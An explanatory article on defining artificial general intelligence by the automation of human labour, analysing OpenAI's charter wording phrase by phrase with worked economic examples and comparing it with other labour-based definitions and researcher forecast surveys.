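# Artificial general intelligence defined as the automation of human labour, and how belief in it shapes investment

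## What artificial general intelligence means and why labour entered its definition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, unlike narrow AI, which does only one kind of task well. People who use the term broadly agree on this, but disagree about how many tasks the system must do, which ones, and whose performance counts as the human level. Labour-based definitions set the threshold by the share of human work that AI can do. The best known is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which described AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ability-based definitions set the threshold by cognitive performance or learning, without reference to paid work.

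In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser credits the term "AGI" with steering trillions of dollars of investment. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that the company believes likely marks the start of AGI, as Franzen reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026).

### The history of the term

Before the term "artificial general intelligence" existed, the founders of AI research in the 1950s wanted to build machines with general intelligence. One of them, Herbert Simon, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That did not happen, and most of the field settled for narrower problems. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, illustrate the gap between narrow and general ability with two IBM systems. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but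 could not apply that skill to anything else without substantial reprogramming. Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011 but got a question about Chicago's airports wrong that any frequent flier could have answered. To move Watson into insurance or call-centre work, engineers would have had to rewrite much of it and score new data by hand.

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud wrote for a nanotechnology conference in 1997, when he was a graduate student at the University of Maryland. Gubrud feared an arms race in which factories and armies no longer needed people. He argued that people limit military production because they get tired, go home, make mistakes and sometimes refuse. A thinking machine would have none of these limits, and its owners could copy it without twenty years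 of schooling for each copy. He defined advanced AGI partly by its likeness to the brain, including comparable complexity and speed and the ability to reason with general knowledge. He also defined it by its use, requiring that it be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. It did not have to be conscious, as long as it could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle. He also expected wage labour to "evaporate" as an organising principle of the world economy. Labour was therefore part of the definition from the start, although Gubrud was thinking of what armies and factories need rather than a share of the economy.

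Hardly anyone noticed the first coinage, and the term in use today comes from a second, independent one. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad, human-level capabilities, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that he thought this title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel avoided the rival term "strong AI" because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one, and because its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed rude to the people who had built Deep Blue.

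These researchers were outsiders. The 1990s were an "AI winter", one of the field's periodic slumps, and Goertzel told Musser that if you talked about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase". Their definitions were about minds and had nothing to do with wages. In the book, Goertzel asked for a "reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", plus the ability to solve varied problems and learn to solve ones unknown when the system was built. Legg has since offered a plainer definition, an agent that can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do". Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, makes much the same complaint about both, that they don't specify which problems or which people count.

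Legg then took the phrase, which had marked its users as cranks, into business. He founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and put AGI on the front page of its first business plan. By Kahn's account, this made DeepMind the first company to pursue AGI as a business goal. Legg says in *From academia to industry* that its early investors included Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. Google bought the company in early 2014. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and its charter, with the labour-based wording, followed in 2018. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which said the investment would "support us building artificial general intelligence", according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

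OpenAI's emphasis on AGI has varied since. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described as less about AGI and more about power. The mission sentence remained, however, and less than five months later the company was welcoming people to "the AGI era".

### Why work became a yardstick

Researchers had proposed economic measures of AI before OpenAI published its charter. Kahn treats the charter as the first time people measured AGI in financial as well as cognitive terms, which may be true of companies. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge reading a text conversation cannot tell it from a person. To pass Nilsson's test, AI would have to be able to do economically important jobs. Adams and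 colleagues adopted a similar goal for their own roadmap, defining human-level AI as machines that could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. They thought human intelligence was so varied that a detailed measure of it was practically impossible, and a high-level goal of this kind was the best the group could agree on.

Earlier tests of machine intelligence had also proved misleading. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies advanced AI, reports that leading researchers in the 1950s thought a successful chess machine would reach the core of human intellect. As late as 1976, the mathematician I. J. Good thought a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring ultra-intelligent machines very close. Machines later beat every human player, but general intelligence did not follow. Conversation was also an unreliable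 test. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that ran mostly on fixed rules, convinced some users that it understood them.

Thousands of occupations are harder to automate with a single shortcut, but engineers can find a separate shortcut for each. MIRI gives the example of Google's early driverless car, which depended on precise road maps that Google had made beforehand, an approach that an AI scientist of the 1960s might never have considered. Nilsson saw this difficulty and argued for general systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special-purpose machine for each one. A labour-based definition that doesn't require such general systems measures how much work AI can do, but not how general any single system is.

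Defining artificial general intelligence by labour has practical advantages. Tasks as different as translation and boiler repair both earn wages, so an economist can add up the wages and say what share of the total a machine could take over. Researchers have no agreed way to add a gain in memory to a gain in reasoning. Work is also observable, because statistical agencies already count jobs and hours, and a customer can see whether the boiler runs.

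MIRI suggests turning this into an examination by listing economically important jobs and setting a vocational test for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. It concedes that this is a little unfair, since probably no single human could pass them all. But it argues that many unusually able people could pass nearly any of the exams after a lifetime's training in that one skill, and that an AGI with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep would train much faster. Still, if AI has to pass every exam on the list, "human level" refers to the abilities of a whole workforce rather than those of one person.

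The automation of work also concerns everyone in a way that a score on a memory test does not, because most people live on wages or depend on somebody who does. In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, Nilsson (1984) was already asking whether thinking machines would reduce the need for human toil and so cause unemployment, and he found two opposed camps on the question.

Defining artificial general intelligence by the market value of work leaves out whatever people do unpaid. Goertzel has proposed a "coffee test", in which a robot enters an unfamiliar house, finds the machine and the coffee, and works out how to make a cup. This is a demanding test of general ability, but almost nobody earns a living by doing it. Most of the world's cooking and child-rearing is also unpaid.

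### A receptionist's week

Claims about automating work confuse tasks with jobs. A task is a single piece of work with a result, and a job is a set of tasks that one worker is responsible for. For a receptionist at a dental practice, booking an appointment and filling in an insurance form are both tasks. The job also includes being responsible for how they turn out. If two patients arrive for the same slot, the receptionist has to sort it out, even if another person or a piece of software made the booking.

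Suppose, with invented figures, that the receptionist works 40 hours a week at $20 an hour, so that the practice pays $800:

| Work | Hours a week | Cost at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Phone calls and bookings | 20 | $400 |
| Insurance forms and records | 8 | $160 |
| Looking after people at the desk | 6 | $120 |
| Tidying, deliveries, helping patients through the door | 6 | $120 |

Now a company offers an AI service that handles the calls and forms to a good standard for $100 a week. The receptionist would need three hours to check its output, at a cost of $60, so the practice could pay $160 for work that now costs it $560. This is feasible automation, meaning that AI could do the work well enough at an acceptable cost, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Feasible automation here covers 28 of the 40 hours, or 70 per cent.

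Adoption, by contrast, means that the practice actually hands the work to AI, and there are many reasons why it might not. The booking software may be too old to connect, patients may hang up on a synthetic voice, or the dentist may never hear of the service. If it doesn't, a researcher measuring feasible automation at this desk would still record 70 per cent, while one measuring adoption would record zero. Even with adoption, the practice may want somebody at the desk during all 40 opening hours, so the job would remain after AI had taken over most of its tasks.

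Nilsson first required that programs perform the jobs, but later decided to test only whether they could, regardless of whether anyone actually automated the work. Part of his reason was that many present jobs will disappear anyway, as the making of buggy whips did. His choice seems sensible for a definition of AGI, because a dentist's slowness to adopt a machine is no evidence of what the machine can do. But capability alone is the wrong measure for wages and employment. According to METR's *AGI*, an overview by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, the effect on jobs depends on adoption rates and regulatory barriers as well as on how fast capabilities advance.

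Carrying a parcel, the last row of the table, is physical work and needs a robot, whereas calls and forms are cognitive work that a computer can do just by receiving and sending data. METR's overview reserves the term AGI for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects that take months. Being unable to carry the receptionist's parcels therefore doesn't count against an AI under METR's definition, but it does under Nilsson's, because he spoke of jobs, and many jobs involve lifting things. Two people using these different definitions can agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

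### How a frontier lab spends ahead of its income

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Its main input is compute, the processing capacity used to train models and run them for customers. Compute comes from data centres full of specialised chips. Data centres take a long time to plan, power and build, so a lab has to commit to capacity years before it knows what its models will be able to do with it. Spending on lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power supply is called capital expenditure. Sometimes the lab pays for these assets, and sometimes a cloud company pays and rents the capacity to the lab on a long contract. The lab then trains a model and sells its use, by subscription or by the amount of text processed. When sales do not cover the next, larger round of orders for capacity, the lab raises the difference from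 outside investors.

OpenAI shows how large the gap between spending and revenue can be. According to Kahn, the company has reportedly told investors that it took in $13 billion of revenue in 2025, burned $8 billion in cash and does not expect to break even until 2030. If cash burn is spending minus revenue, OpenAI spent about $21 billion, or about $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) concedes that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird, and attributes it to a belief in a future of universal prosperity. Because Altman has to raise the money, his confidence is weak evidence that the belief is true, but it is better evidence that present sales alone do not explain the purchases.

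Whether a lab builds a data centre can depend on how likely it thinks models are to automate office work. For example, a data centre might cost $10 billion and open in two years. It would earn $15 billion after running costs if models could by then take over a large part of office work, but $4 billion if they had improved only a little. Ignoring interest, the project breaks even on average when the chance of the higher earnings is about 55 per cent, because 0.55 × 15 + 0.45 × 4 is roughly 10. A lab that puts the chance at 70 per cent would build, and one that puts it at 40 per cent would not. Both have to decide now, so the lab that builds will spend the money before it knows how much models will improve.

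Anyone who wants to judge a decision like that needs to ask what AI would have to do to cross the threshold, whether it is on course to do so, and how much spending that belief justifies. The answer to the third question does not follow from the first two. A service that could cover 70 per cent of the receptionist's hours earns its maker nothing until the dentist buys it, and it may not earn much even then if five competitors offer the same service.

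## The OpenAI definition, phrase by phrase

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition appears in the sentence that states the company's mission, and the rest of the charter does not explain it. Yet OpenAI's promise to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first depends on this definition. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger, and estimating that chance requires deciding what would count as AGI.

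OpenAI has not settled the matter since. Altman's principles of April 2026 do not restate the definition. When the company released GPT-6 Astra that September, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes another account of the same briefing, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term.

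The charter's wording is more definite than that, because each phrase refers to something measurable. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, scored several definitions of AGI on whether independent judges could use them to settle a claim that AGI has arrived. The charter got partial marks on all five criteria. It compares AI with human workers, but does not specify which occupations count or what quality, supervision, cost and time the comparison allows. Nobody has replicated this one author's scores, but readers can easily check the gaps against the charter's text.

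### "Highly autonomous"

Autonomy is the extent to which a system operates without human intervention or guidance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares ways to measure it, including a five-level scale that ranges from systems that can do a single automated task to systems that do every task without oversight or control. "Highly" autonomous presumably means below the top of such a scale, but OpenAI does not say how far below.

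At the dental practice in the earlier example, an AI service did 28 hours of calls and forms a week and the receptionist spent three hours checking them. That is about six minutes of checking for each hour of work, and most people would probably accept such a service as highly autonomous. If the checking took 20 hours, the practice would still save eight hours a week, but calling the service highly autonomous would be hard to justify. The kind of checking matters too. A receptionist who reads through the day's bookings in the evening leaves the AI far more freedom than one who has to approve each booking before the patient hangs up.

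*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user. It sketches how one example agent would handle the same request at each of five levels. The model stays the same because the paper treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. If that is right, a company could bring a model closer to the charter's definition of AGI without making it more capable, for example by removing a confirmation button.

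In *Levels of AGI*, Google DeepMind's framework, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) also give autonomy its own scale, but they expect higher levels of autonomy to come as capabilities advance. Both positions can be true, since a system's capability limits how much autonomy it is sensible to give it, and the developer chooses a level within that limit. The limit seems more relevant to a definition of AGI than the developer's choice, because a model should not fail to qualify just because a cautious company makes it ask permission.

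Supervision also costs money. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) observes that the first widely used AI products were mostly for tasks where a person can verify the output in seconds, such as chat and short pieces of code. It predicts a gap between what AI agents can carry out and what people can afford to verify. Checking a long legal review properly may take a lawyer nearly as long as writing one. If a firm skips the check because it is too expensive, the AI is working without supervision, but that doesn't show it is reliable enough to work that way.

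### "Outperform humans"

The charter does not rank speed, cost and quality as measures of whether a system outperforms humans. Suppose a translator takes a day over an instruction manual, charges $400 and makes two mistakes. An AI that takes a minute, costs $1 and makes five mistakes outperforms the translator on speed and cost but not on quality. A toaster maker might accept the extra mistakes, but an insulin pump maker would not. Each measure also gives odd results by itself. On cost alone, a recorded telephone menu outperforms receptionists. On quality alone, a system that drafted slightly better contracts at $10,000 an hour would outperform lawyers, though hardly any firm would use it.

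A reasonable reading combines quality and cost, so the AI must produce work at least as good as a person's for less money, including the cost of checking it. Strictly, "outperform" means doing better than people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the policy research organisation RAND, loosens this to work "at or above human level". The difference is small once cost is included, because equal work for less money is already an improvement for whoever pays.

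It also matters which humans the AI has to outperform. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that company definitions of this kind could refer to the best person at a task, a person chosen at random or an average of all humanity. An adult picked at random cannot fill a tooth, so an AI could beat the average person at dentistry and still be useless to a dental practice. Employers pay for people who have learned the work, so the comparison only makes sense with them. That still leaves a choice between the typical dentist and the best one. An AI slightly better than the typical dentist would outperform about half the profession, but patients with difficult cases would still want a dentist who is better than the AI.

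People also work with tools. An accountant in 2018 had a spreadsheet, and an accountant today may have an AI assistant. If we compare an AI working alone with an accountant who uses the same model, the AI outperforms the pair only when the accountant adds nothing worth paying for. This is a much harder test than beating the accountant of 2018, and it gets harder each time a better model also improves the accountant's work.

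### "Most"

Sarma and colleagues note that the charter's wording leaves unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Even if "most" simply means more than half, somebody has to decide what to count. Take an invented economy with three kinds of paid work:

| Kind of work | Share of hours | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Desk work | 40% | 60% |
| Physical work | 45% | 30% |
| Personal care | 15% | 10% |

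An AI that outperformed people at all the desk work and nothing else would cover 60 per cent of wages but only 40 per cent of hours, so it would be AGI if "most" refers to wages but not if it refers to hours. A robot that was excellent at physical work and care but hopeless at a desk would cover 60 per cent of hours and 40 per cent of wages, so it would be AGI only if "most" refers to hours. Two machines with no skills in common could therefore each qualify, depending on what is counted. The counts disagree because an hour of desk work in this economy pays 2.25 times as much as an hour of other work.

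Counting jobs gives the same answer as counting hours if everyone works the same number of hours and does only one kind of work. But real jobs combine several kinds. If the AI service could do the work that takes up 70 per cent of the receptionist's hours, someone counting jobs would have to decide whether to count that as seven-tenths of a job or none.

Tasks are the least reliable thing to count because they have no natural size. "Answering the phone" may be one task or four: greeting the patient, checking the diary, offering a time and confirming it. Whoever draws up the list can give desk work more weight by splitting it into many tasks while counting "plastering a wall" as one. Hours and wages are harder to manipulate this way. Fletcher and Khan report that Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, set a similar threshold at half of "money-weighted" jobs.

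### "Work"

OpenAI wrote "work", not "cognitive work", so the literal reading includes physical work. If we exclude physical work and personal care from the count in the invented economy because both require a physical presence, only desk work remains. An AI then has to outperform people at just over half of the desk work, which lowers the threshold from just over 50 per cent of all wages to just over 30 per cent.

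Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, leave physical skills out of their ability-based definition because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". That is a good reason when defining cognition, but not when defining AGI by economic value, since customers pay plumbers for manual work as well as for knowing where the leak is. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions in talk about AGI, treats the choice either way as a value judgement, because it depends on which tasks people think are worth including.

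Even under the literal reading, a company could meet the definition without building robots. In the invented economy, the desk-work AI still passes when work is measured by wages and physical work is included. It passes because desk work is well paid, so changes in pay could change the result.

### "Economically valuable"

*Unsocial Intelligence* points out that OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable work" implies that other kinds of work are less valuable. It is also unclear whether the phrase covers unpaid work such as child-rearing, which a nursery would charge for.

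Suppose people in the invented economy also do 50 hours of unpaid care for every 100 hours of paid work. Personal care makes up 15 per cent of paid hours and 10 per cent of wages, so at the same rate the unpaid care would be worth about 33 per cent of all wages. Including it raises the value of all work from 100 to about 133, and desk work's 60 is then only 45 per cent of the total. The desk-work AI, which passed when only wages counted, now fails. It would fail with anything above 30 hours of unpaid care.

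Wages also differ from place to place. The same AI, doing the same things, would also fail in a country with the same mix of hours but equal pay for every hour, because desk work would earn 40 per cent of wages there.

A harder problem is that AI itself can change the prices. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that pay for complex but easily measured tasks will fall towards the cost of the compute needed to do them, regardless of the prestige or training they once required. Suppose the wage bill is $100, with $60 for desk work, $30 for physical work and $10 for care. If the price of desk work falls by 90 per cent and the amount of each kind of work stays the same, desk work is worth $6 out of a total of $46, or about 13 per cent. An AI that outperforms people only at desk work would then fall far short of "most", even though its abilities have not changed.

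Any fall in price of more than one third would make the AI fail the definition, because a fall of one third brings desk work down to $40, exactly half of the new total of $80. Customers would probably buy more desk work at the lower price, which would offset part of the fall. After a 90 per cent cut, however, they would have to buy nearly seven times as much for desk work to get back to half. An AI could therefore meet the definition on the day of its release and stop meeting it once businesses' use of it had lowered the price of desk work.

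### Fixing the list of work or letting it grow

One fix is to choose a base year, list the paid work people did that year, and permanently weight each kind of work by its wages in that year. Desk work then still counts for 60 per cent, however cheap it becomes. Statisticians measure inflation in a similar way, using a fixed basket of goods.

With this repair, however, the list goes out of date. An AI might master the work of 2018 but be unable to do occupations that have developed since. Once machines have done some of the old work for long enough, there may be no practising workers left to compare them with. The choice of year also affects the result, and a company announcing AGI would have a reason to prefer a year when the work its product does well was expensive.

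The alternative is to add new work as it appears and use current wages. This keeps the definition tied to what people now pay one another to do, but the standard keeps changing. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) rejects the charter definition as "not assessable" because an evaluator would have to test AI against an ever-growing set of tasks. This objection doesn't apply to a list fixed at a base year, which is finite, so testing AI against it would be slow and expensive but possible.

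Another problem with a growing list is that people leave work that machines have taken over and look for work that machines do badly. Suppose the displaced desk workers find new occupations that the AI cannot do and earn $60 between them, as they did before. The total is now $106, and the old desk work accounts for $6 of it, or less than 6 per cent. If this happens after every advance, AI could take over one kind of work after another and never reach half of the total. An economist may find AI's share informative, because it shows that people still have paid work, but it is a badly misleading test of what the AI can do.

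### What farming shows about both repairs

The online education company DeepLearning.AI says in *Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* that OpenAI's definition, had it been written in the early 1900s, would have described the internal combustion engine. Agriculture accounted for 70 per cent of the world's work at that time, by the company's figure.

If the list of work were fixed in 1900, with farming making up 70 per cent of it, machines would need to outperform people at about 71 per cent of farm work to cover half of all work (0.71 × 0.70 ≈ 0.50). Tractors, combine harvesters and milking machines have plausibly done that in countries where farming is largely mechanised, so they would count as AGI under the fixed list.

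The growing list gives the right answer. By the time machines had taken over farm work in those countries, most workers were in factories, shops and offices, and farming was a small part of all work. But the machines fail this test because people moved to other work, not because the machines lack general ability. If the displaced farm workers had found no other work, the same tractors would have come much closer to passing.

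Whether a tractor is "highly autonomous", given that it needs a driver, depends on how one measures supervision. If one driver ploughs in an hour what 20 people could dig by hand, the driver's time is 5 per cent of the labour replaced. The receptionist's three hours of checking are about 11 per cent of the 28 hours that the AI service replaced, so by this measure the tractor is more autonomous than the AI service. The tractor does not count as highly autonomous only if autonomy means that the machine decides on the steps and people only set the goal and check the result.

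Driverless farm machines would pass even that test. One could plough, another pick fruit and a third milk cows, and together they might outperform people at most of the work of 1900. They would qualify under OpenAI's definition because it says "systems", in the plural. Aguilera Briones likewise describes economic definitions as covering a system or a collection of systems. To exclude the farm machines, the definition must require a single system to do all the work it counts, since a driverless plough cannot milk a cow. With that requirement, the fixed list also gives the right answer on farming.

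### Whether economic value is the right thing to measure

Farm machinery illustrates the general objection that economic value is not a cognitive property. Aguilera Briones argues that a machine can displace workers without matching their abilities, because it is cheap and easy to deploy in large numbers. A supermarket's self-checkout, for example, replaces a cashier by making customers do the scanning, and it has no understanding of groceries. Aguilera Briones also argues that a machine could match human thinking in areas where nobody pays for it, and this would not count toward meeting the definition.

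Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. Their example is a good argument against their target, measuring AGI by revenue or profit, as OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once did in their partnership. It is a weaker argument against the charter, because the iPhone does not outperform people at most of the work they do. The self-checkout also fails the charter's test if "outperform" includes quality and "highly autonomous" rules out handing the work to the customer. The charter does not measure AGI by the number of workers displaced or the money earned, which are the measures the objection is strongest against.

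The second part of the objection does apply to the charter, which does not count unpaid abilities such as those in Goertzel's coffee test. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google DeepMind* reports that Morris and colleagues similarly criticise the charter's wording for not covering everything that might belong to general intelligence.

Defenders of economic definitions reply that AGI matters because of its effect on work, so a definition should measure what society cares about. This is a good reason to track AI's effect on labour. Aguilera Briones accepts the argument for forecasting that effect, but not for calling the result a measurement of cognition.

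The reply also proves less than it seems to, because "outperform" refers to what AI can do, while the effect on society depends on adoption. Sarma and colleagues describe a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, who could both be right. If they were, a government preparing for unemployment would learn very little about the following 15 years from the fact that AI had met the charter definition in 2030.

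### A less ambiguous version

The charter's definition can be read in 96 ways, given three measures of performance, two groups of humans, four ways of counting "most", and separate choices about whether to include unpaid work and physical work. Different limits on supervision would add more. Some readings fit the text and the farming example better than others.

"Economically valuable" work is more naturally measured by wages than by hours. Counting only paid work avoids having to invent prices for unpaid work, but it leaves out most of the world's care work. "Work" without a qualifier includes physical work, which the system may do through robots. Without a base year, falling prices could undo the result, and 2018, when OpenAI wrote the definition, is the least arbitrary choice. Using world wages fits a mission meant to benefit all of humanity, although it gives more weight to work in rich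 countries. Requiring a single system goes beyond the charter's wording, but without that requirement the word "general" would add nothing to the definition.

With these choices, AGI is a single AI system, run in any number of copies, that could do the work that earned more than half of the world's wages in 2018. It would have to do that work at least as well as a typical worker in each occupation did with that year's tools, and at a lower total cost, while people only set the goals and check the results.

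## Stricter and looser definitions based on human work

OpenAI's definition requires AI to outperform people at most paid work. Some other labour-based definitions require less, such as the work of one person at a computer, and others require more, up to every task that any worker does. They also differ on whether physical work counts and how much the AI may cost, so they cannot all be ranked from loosest to strictest.

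### From one remote worker to every occupation

The least demanding definition in common use is an AI that can replace a remote worker, someone who does a whole job through a computer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the phrase "drop-in remote worker" in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He imagined an agent that joins a company like a new employee, messages colleagues, uses the usual software and spends weeks on a project without help. The definition excludes physical work but includes dealing with people, which makes it hard to test. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, but leaves out projects that require human interaction. An AI could complete all of these projects and still be unable to do the job of a remote medical receptionist,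 who talks to patients all day.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also limits AGI to non-physical work but sets a higher standard. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

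Definitions that cover the whole economy include physical work. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that set the threshold at machines doing more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The paper took its tasks from O\*NET, a US database of occupations that includes roofers as well as accountants. The machines only had to meet the threshold "collectively", so a separate machine for each task would be enough. A stricter definition requires machines to do 90 per cent of the jobs of a base year. AI that could do just over nine tenths of the tasks in every job, but never the rest, would meet the first definition without being able to do any job completely.

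High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers the remaining tenth and adds a limit on cost. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports a survey of 352 researchers, defined it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues kept that sentence for their 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in serving on a jury.

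Full automation of labour applies the same test to occupations. It is reached when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. A shorter definition, AI that can do "any economically valuable task", also includes physical work that people pay for, such as moving pianos. It is less strict in that it sets no limit on cost and no standard of quality.

Some of these definitions imply others. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than workers can also do any economically valuable task, and so can do 90 per cent of them. Replacing a remote worker is usually easier than meeting any of these definitions, but the 90 per cent definition does not guarantee it. If remote jobs were less than a tenth of all jobs, machines could do 90 per cent of jobs without being able to do any remote job.

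HLMI should also mean full, or very nearly full, automation of labour, because occupations consist of tasks. Full automation of labour is less certain to mean HLMI, because a machine can take over an occupation without doing each of its tasks. Automatic lifts, for example, replaced lift attendants without pulling the attendant's lever. So if either definition is stricter, it is HLMI.

### Definitions by effect and by profile

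Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. An AI could qualify while lacking many human abilities, for instance by automating scientific research. Karnofsky also listed conditions that he thought would probably be enough, including AI that could do the tasks that earned over half of the world's wages in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers. That condition is close to the charter's threshold, but Karnofsky considered it only one way for AI to be transformative.

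A definition based on AI's effects depends on adoption, so nobody can apply it to a model on the day of its release. Aguilera Briones holds that, without evidence that AI is substituting for labour, it is undecided whether AI meets economic definitions in general. This is the right evidence for transformative AI, but HLMI requires only that automation be feasible.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use everything a person working remotely can use, and can work alone for days or weeks. It would run as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which he summed up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would have no body, but could control robots and laboratory equipment through a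 computer. Amodei describes the AI's characteristics and does not require it to cover any particular share of the economy.

### Two imagined systems

Suppose one system does all computer work better and more cheaply than any professional, but cannot move an object. Suppose another can match even the best worker in any occupation, using robots for physical work, but costs ten times the worker's wage.

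| Definition | Physical work counts | Limit on cost | Desk system | Costly system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a remote worker | No | None | Passes | Passes on ability |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | No | Five times human cost | Passes | Fails |
| 90% of base-year tasks | Yes | None | Fails | Passes |
| Any economically valuable task | Yes | None | Fails | Passes |
| High-level machine intelligence | Yes | Below human cost | Fails | Fails |
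| Full automation of labour | Yes | Below human cost | Fails | Fails |
| Transformative AI | Only through its effect | None | Depends on use | Depends on use |
| Powerful AI | No | None | Passes if fast and numerous | Fails |

The costly system meets the 90 per cent definition because it can match the best worker at each task and therefore beats the median one. Its cost would have to halve to meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, and fall by more than 90 per cent to meet HLMI. The system does not meet the definition of full automation of labour, but its existence might suggest that engineers could build a cheaper one, and the definition requires only that such a system "could be built".

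Karnofsky's definition gives the least predictable results. Nobody would hire the costly system as a waiter, but a drug company might pay ten times a salary for a copy of the best vaccine researcher, because it cannot hire a second one at any price. If enough such copies sped up science, the system could be transformative without replacing any waiters. It would still not be Amodei's country of geniuses, because it only equals the best scientists and would be ruinously expensive in large numbers. At ten times a $100,000 salary, a million copies would cost $1 trillion a year.

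An investor who pays for data centres because they expect AI to be able to do every job is relying on a definition with a cost limit, whether or not they state the limit. The desk system could earn a great deal even though it fails four of the definitions in the table. The costly system passes three of them, but few customers would buy it.

### What researchers predicted in 2023

In October 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. It gave full automation of labour a 10 per cent chance by 2037 and a 50 per cent chance by 2116. The 50 per cent dates are 69 years apart, although the two milestones sound nearly equivalent.

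Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to them. Both dates are years in which the average of these curves reached 50 per cent. They are not the middle answers, although people often call them medians. If half of a group gave HLMI a 90 per cent chance by 2047 and the other half gave it 10 per cent, the average would be 50 per cent, although nobody in the group thought the odds were even.

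The forecasts were also unstable. A smaller survey little more than a year earlier had produced dates of 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation, which were 13 and 48 years later than the new ones. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. From 2016 to 2022, by contrast, the HLMI date had moved by one year, and the date for full automation had become 28 years later.

A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace 2024) objected that only 15 per cent of the invited researchers had replied, and that those unconcerned about AI may have ignored the invitation. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, though this doesn't show what the people who never answered think. Low response could shift both dates, but it is a poor explanation for the gap between them, because both questions went to people who replied.

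### Why two similar questions got different answers

According to AI Impacts, the research group that runs the surveys, some participants answered the question about HLMI and others the one about full automation, so no one had to reconcile the two dates. But the gap between the dates is unlikely to be due to chance, since 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 the one about full automation, and the gap exceeded 60 years in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

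Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know its cause. It may be a framing effect, in which the wording alone changes people's answers. Researchers may picture a short piece of work like those in AI tests when they read "task", and a surgeon operating on a patient when they read "occupation".

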